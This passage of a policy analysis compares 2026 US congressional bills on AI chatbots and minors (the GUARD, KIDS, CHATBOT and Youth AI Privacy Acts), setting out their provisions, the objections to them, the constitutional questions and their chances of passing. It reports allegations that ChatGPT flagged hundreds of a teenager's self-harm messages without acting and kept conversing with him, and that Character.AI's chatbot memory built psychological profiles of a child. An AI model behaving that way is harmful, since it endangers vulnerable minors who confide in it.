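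Hawley calls the bill "very modest" and told the committee that he and his cosponsors "could've gone a lot broader", according to Duball in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The bill leaves out several things the witnesses wanted. Nhando notes that it requires neither safety testing before release nor any response when a child threatens suicide. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and the GUARD Act would not have required the company to act on any of them.

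### The objections, and what the amendment answers

The amendment does most to address the complaint that the bill would cut teenagers off from ordinary AI tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned in April that under the original definition a homework helper could become a companion just by telling a student "good question". After the amendment, EFF acknowledged that the bill was narrower but objected to the new wording on "emotional disclosures", which it feared could cover a customer service chatbot that sympathises with an angry customer. That reading seems too broad if the simulated interaction must be sustained, but a company facing a $250,000 penalty may not want to take the risk.

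Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called for changes to the ban right after voting for the bill, citing a Texas school that teaches with AI, Medill News Service reported. The committee's version of the ban would probably not cover most classroom software. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told Medill News Service that a generation without access to AI tools would lack the skills to use them. That argument is also much weaker now that the ban leaves out most general-purpose uses.

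*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*, a response to the amended text by the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes a narrower version of the objection. It argues that companions can help minors practise social skills or find emotional support, and that most young people treat them as tools. ITIF does not quantify these benefits, so they can't be weighed against the possible harm to the minority who rely on companions for relationships. The bill's supporters also have no estimate of how many children a ban would protect.

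The privacy objection is also somewhat weaker than it was. EFF originally criticized the bill for requiring identity checks of nearly everyone who used a chatbot. NetChoice, a trade association whose members have included Google and Meta, warned before the committee vote that the data would become "honeypots" for criminals, Roll Call reported. An adult asking a general-purpose chatbot about an embarrassing illness would now usually avoid a check, but adults who use AI companions would still face one, and many of them discuss equally private matters.

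App-store checks could reduce the danger, since the chatbot company would learn a user's age without receiving the identity document. EFF replies that these checks still depend on a person's real identity and that millions of Americans lack current identification. The bill also allows other reasonable methods, which may help some of them. But repeated checks are hard to reconcile with the bill's limits on keeping data, because a company must either store the evidence or collect it again, as EFF pointed out about the first version. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but told the committee that the privacy risks still needed work.

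The amendment does not let parents consent to a companion account for their child. EFF gives the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. If the storyteller counts as a companion, the child could not legally have an account, even with the parent's approval. Hawley has defended the bereaved families as "all engaged parents" in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Their experience is good evidence that attentive parents can miss what happens in a private chat. That is a good reason to block companions by default, but a weaker reason to overrule a parent who understands the product and consents.

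ITIF also objects that companies would face a patchwork of state rules. The original bill already let states set stronger protections, and the committee left that clause unchanged. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills, so companies could face real costs. But removing stronger state protections would leave children less protected, particularly while the federal bill has no rules for a crisis.

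### The constitutional question

Courts would have to consider whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's lawsuit proceed in May 2025. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech, though she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. She did not rule that AI content loses protection when it causes foreseeable harm, although Computer Weekly described the ruling that way. Her decision does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it.

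Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told Medill News Service that AI companies have only a "diluted" speech interest in chatbot replies. Even if courts agree with him, adults who must prove their age before messaging a chatbot would have their own free speech claim, because the messages they type are speech too.

Supporters' best precedent on age verification is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 in June 2025 to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, so a state may check ages to keep them from it, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.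 That reasoning supports age checks for companions that offer sexual role-play.

It gives much less support to a ban on chatbots that offer friendship. Minors have a right to most speech that isn't sexual, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to them. It applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by narrowly tailored means. California's studies were not enough to meet that standard because they showed a correlation between games and aggression but didn't prove that the games caused it. The research on companions and loneliness that Prinstein described to Congress has the same weakness. Opponents could also point to parental controls as a less restrictive alternative.

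The government could answer that the bill regulates how a product behaves and that no video game in 2011 stored months of a child's private conversations. But the definition depends partly on whether a chatbot's replies suggest affection, which looks like regulation of content. ITIF considers the bill unlikely to survive in court. If judges treat chatbot output as speech, ITIF seems right about the ban on non-sexual companions, but its prediction seems much weaker for the sexual offence. The committee added a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

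### The companies and the bill's prospects

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Character.AI do not appear to have publicly endorsed or opposed the GUARD Act. Blumenthal warned the committee that companies would fight it "behind the scenes", whatever they said in public. NetChoice opposes the bill, but that doesn't show where any individual member stands.

OpenAI has backed other measures. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reported in *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) that the company endorsed that bill in May 2026. In a letter to California's governor that August, OpenAI (2026) supported a state bill on children's safety with companion chatbots. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google has helped write state chatbot bills while seeking exemptions. Google's approach in the states suggests that it may care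 more about how a companion is defined than about whether there is a ban.

The House has its own GUARD Act, H.R. 8623, which Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced on the day of the Senate committee's vote. The *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the original Senate wording, including age checks for all chatbots, the 30-minute reminder and the $100,000 maximum penalty, so the early objections still apply in full. The bill went to the Judiciary and the Energy and Commerce committees, and by August it had eight sponsors, according to BillTrack50.

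The version of the bill reported by committee has been on the Senate calendar since 11 May 2026. It was still awaiting a floor vote in early September, according to the advocacy page *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, and no vote has been reported since. Also in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

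The GUARD Act could also pass as part of a larger deal. By August, child-safety groups were pushing to add it to a package that Blackburn's office was discussing with the Trump administration, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In return for new federal rules, the package would stop states from regulating the subjects it covered. The GUARD Act might then pass without its clause allowing states to set stricter rules. Unless both chambers approve the same text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill's sponsors will have to introduce it again.

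## The other bills in the House and Senate

The other main chatbot bills would let minors keep using chatbots but would regulate how companies offer them. The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act on 5 August. All three cover both general-purpose chatbots and AI companions, so they avoid having to distinguish between the two, which makes the GUARD Act hard to apply.

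### The House KIDS Act

The KIDS Act combines 13 proposals, most of them about social media, games and privacy. Its chatbot rules are in one short title, the SAFE BOTs Act, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. They apply when a company knows or should know that a user is under 17.

A chatbot would have to tell such a user that it is an AI system, at the first interaction and whenever the user asks. It could not claim to be a licensed professional. If the user brought up suicide, it would have to give details of a crisis hotline. Companies would also need reasonable policies to make the chatbot suggest a break after three hours of uninterrupted conversation, and to address sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

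The list of harms those policies must address does not include suicide or self-harm. The hotline notice is the only requirement concerning either, and according to Matthew Raine, ChatGPT already showed his son hotline numbers and then continued the conversation.

Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the bill requires parental controls for chatbots, but the chatbot title contains no such requirement. The package does require parental tools on social media platforms, but it defines those platforms by features such as searchable usernames and the sharing of users' own content, so ChatGPT would probably fall outside the definition. The privacy title would give parents some control by requiring their consent before a company collects personal information from a child under 14, up from 13 now.

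The bill would also require the National Institutes of Health to run a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health, the kind of long-term research Prinstein put first.

### The CHATBOT Act and family accounts

Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026 with Republican John Curtis of Utah and Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), would allow a child under 13 to use a chatbot only through a family account. A teenager would need a parent's consent, and the company would have to notify the parent when the teenager tried to sign up. If the parent consented without setting up a family account, the teenager's settings would stay locked at their most protective level.

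In a family account, parents could limit the child's time, turn off notifications and unprompted messages, and decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child wrote. They could also read every conversation. That could expose a teenager who tells a chatbot about abuse at home, because the original text has no exception for this. The House bill, by contrast, states that nothing in it requires the disclosure of a minor's messages.

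The Senate Commerce Committee's amended version adds requirements for companies to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and, where a family account exists, notify the parents. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to prevent chatbots from "facilitating suicidal ideation", according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, or from "materially assisting suicide", according to its *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The difference matters in a case like Adam Raine's, because a chatbot could validate suicidal thoughts without materially assisting the act.

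Since Adam was 16, the notice to parents would have reached his family only if they had chosen a family account.

Bills in both chambers may not cover chatbots built into other products. The original CHATBOT Act covers services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot, and the KIDS Act exempts companies whose chat function is incidental to a service's main purpose. Snap could argue that neither bill covers My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, and Meta could try a similar argument for Meta AI in Instagram.

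The CHATBOT Act's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association and the America First Policy Institute. Curtis and Schiff also introduced their own bill in June, the SAFE KIDS Act, which responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Sen. Curtis's office said Cruz included several of the SAFE KIDS Act's ideas in the CHATBOT Act.

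### The Youth AI Privacy Act and chatbot memory

Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would limit a chatbot's use of past conversations with a minor. The version he brought to the committee, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute (as modified again)* (2026), would let a chatbot use personal data only from the current session. A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first. A parent could extend the session to at most 30 days.

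The bill's findings state that long conversations weaken safeguards, which matches Torney's explanation for failures like the one the Raines allege. The limit would also prevent the kind of psychological profile that Garcia said Character.AI built through its chatbot's memory. But a chatbot without access to Monday's remark about suicide is less likely to recognize a veiled one on Friday, and testers had already found that chatbots miss warning signs spread over a long conversation. Markey's text lets companies process messages to identify and address risks, but it also bars older personal data from affecting the chatbot's replies, so it is unclear whether companies could use the results to change those replies.

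Cruz proposed removing the 30-day maximum and automatic deletion by default (IAPP, *US Senate committee approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*). He argued that parents should be able to choose a longer memory for uses such as language learning (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory put children at risk. The committee adopted a modified version of Cruz's amendment, so the final limits may be looser than Markey's.

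Markey's text would also ban advertising to minors, unprompted messages, usage rewards and typing bubbles that make a chatbot seem human. It would bar companies from training AI models on minors' personal data except to find and fix safety risks. This rule would have addressed part of the states' objection to Character.AI's sale, but only for users the company knew were minors.

### Lawsuits by families

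The Youth AI Privacy Act lost its private right of action, which would have let individuals sue, in committee, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC had endorsed the bill. The KIDS Act and the original CHATBOT Act leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general.

The remedy senators favoured most at the hearing depends on the AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, so OpenAI could not defend against a claim under it by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. Neither the House package nor the Commerce Committee's August votes included the bill.

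The table compares the three bills that set rules for minors' access to chatbots or for chatbots' responses to suicidal users. The CHATBOT Act column combines the April text with the committee's description of its amendments.

| | GUARD Act | KIDS Act, chatbot rules | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI companions for the ban; all chatbots for disclosures and offences | Consumer chatbots, except incidental chat functions | Services that mainly provide a chatbot, except narrow or educational tools |
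| Main duty | Verify ages and block minors | Disclosures and reasonable policies | Family accounts under 13; parental consent for teenagers |
| Role of parents | None; they cannot consent to access | No chatbot controls; consent to data collection under 14 | Consent, settings and access to conversations |
| Response to suicidal users | No crisis response required; an offence to induce a minor's suicide | Hotline details | Crisis referral; notice to parents with a family account |
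| Enforcer and penalty | US Attorney General, up to $250,000; states can seek court orders | FTC civil penalties; states can seek damages | FTC civil penalties; states can seek damages |
| Families' right to sue | None | None added; state injury claims preserved | None |
| State laws | Allows laws at least as protective | Allows stricter laws | Overrides conflicting laws; allows stricter protection for children |
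| Stage reached | Reported to the Senate, May 2026 | Passed the House, June 2026 | Approved by committee, August 2026 |

### Why the chambers disagree

The main dispute concerns social media. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which the Commerce Committee approved alongside the chatbot bills, would give platforms a duty of care to prevent harms including eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. The KIDS Act contains a bill of the same name without that duty. That version instead calls for "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on a shorter list of harms, including violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

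If a video app kept recommending extreme dieting clips to a girl with anorexia, the Senate bill would let the FTC ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The House bill would not require the company's policies to address eating disorders.

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, defended the KIDS Act as "an important milestone, not a finish line". Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, had opposed the version that Republicans advanced in March, saying they were "handing Big Tech a giant gift" by weakening the states' powers, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). In June he and Guthrie agreed to add privacy protections and let states pass stricter laws. Pallone told the House that states could still impose a duty of care under the new version.

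Blackburn, the Senate bill's sponsor, said she would support a bill only if it included the duty of care, because companies would otherwise keep putting profit ahead of children's safety. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Blumenthal called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate". Cantwell argued that the bill would let social media companies get cases against them dismissed.

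Cantwell's claim is hard to reconcile with the text the House passed, which says that it does not preempt state law on contracts, injuries or product liability. A company could still tell a jury that it had met the federal standard, and the jury might give that some weight. Blackburn's objection is better founded, because the House bill omits several harms that parents have campaigned about.

Little of this dispute concerns chatbots. Cruz's summary of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act lists social media, video games, messaging apps and video streaming as covered, and does not mention chatbots. If that list is complete, the duty of care would not apply to ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bill in May.

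On chatbots, both chambers want minors in distress to receive crisis information and the FTC to enforce the rules. They differ on parental consent, parents' access to conversations and whether to protect 17-year-olds, but negotiators could probably settle those points. The larger obstacle is that the House put its chatbot and social media rules in one bill. The Senate would have to amend that bill or pass the CHATBOT Act separately, and either way the House would have to vote again. Cruz said in August that he would seek passage on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House.

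### The White House and state laws

The White House wants Congress to preempt some state AI laws, and child safety has become part of the bargaining. Blackburn has been discussing a package with the White House that would combine preemption on some subjects with her own bill, age verification and a property right in a person's voice and likeness. Zweifel-Keegan's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* says House leaders also expected White House support for the KIDS Act, possibly in return for backing preemption later. Blumenthal urged colleagues to stop the White House "from forming an alliance with Big Tech".

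A broad preemption clause could remove protections in state laws such as California's SB 243. That 2025 law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and it lets people injured by violations sue. The KIDS Act would leave stricter state laws like this one in place, but a later deal could override them. If the new federal rules required only a hotline notice, California's children would have less protection than they do now.

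The original CHATBOT Act also allows states to give "greater protection to children", but it defines a child as someone under 13. State laws protecting teenagers would remain in force unless they conflicted with the federal law, and companies could dispute in court whether they did.

### Industry and free-speech objections

Tech industry trade groups dislike both chambers' approaches but prefer the House's. NetChoice called the amended KIDS Act "a real effort to improve upon" the Senate's approach, though it still considers the House bill unconstitutional. An industry source told Roll Call that companies are more used to a reasonableness standard than to a duty of care.

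The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, objected in *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) that the Senate bills would replace parents' discretion with federal mandates. That is a fair description of Markey's 30-day limit, which no parent could exceed, but it fits the CHATBOT Act poorly, since most of that bill gives parents choices.

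Reason Foundation makes a stronger criticism of the CHATBOT Act's design rules in *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*. It argues that requiring family accounts and particular settings by law would lock in one product design. Chatbots have changed quickly enough since 2025 to make that a real risk.

Free-speech groups object to both chambers' bills. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the KIDS Act would let the government "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". This objection applies more to the social media rules than to the chatbot title, which mostly requires short factual notices. The bill does not require companies to check every user's age, but EFF warned that they would start doing so because they would be liable for what they should have known about a user's age. Liu reported that David Inserra of the Cato Institute,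 a libertarian think tank, called the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act a "dangerous assault on free speech". He objected that the bill would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors and would make platforms responsible for preventing harm from it.

### The end-of-Congress deadline

Like the GUARD Act, these bills will expire if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The House's June vote would then no longer count, and committees in both chambers would have to start again. Even if Congress reached a deal in December, the KIDS Act's chatbot rules would take effect only a year after enactment.
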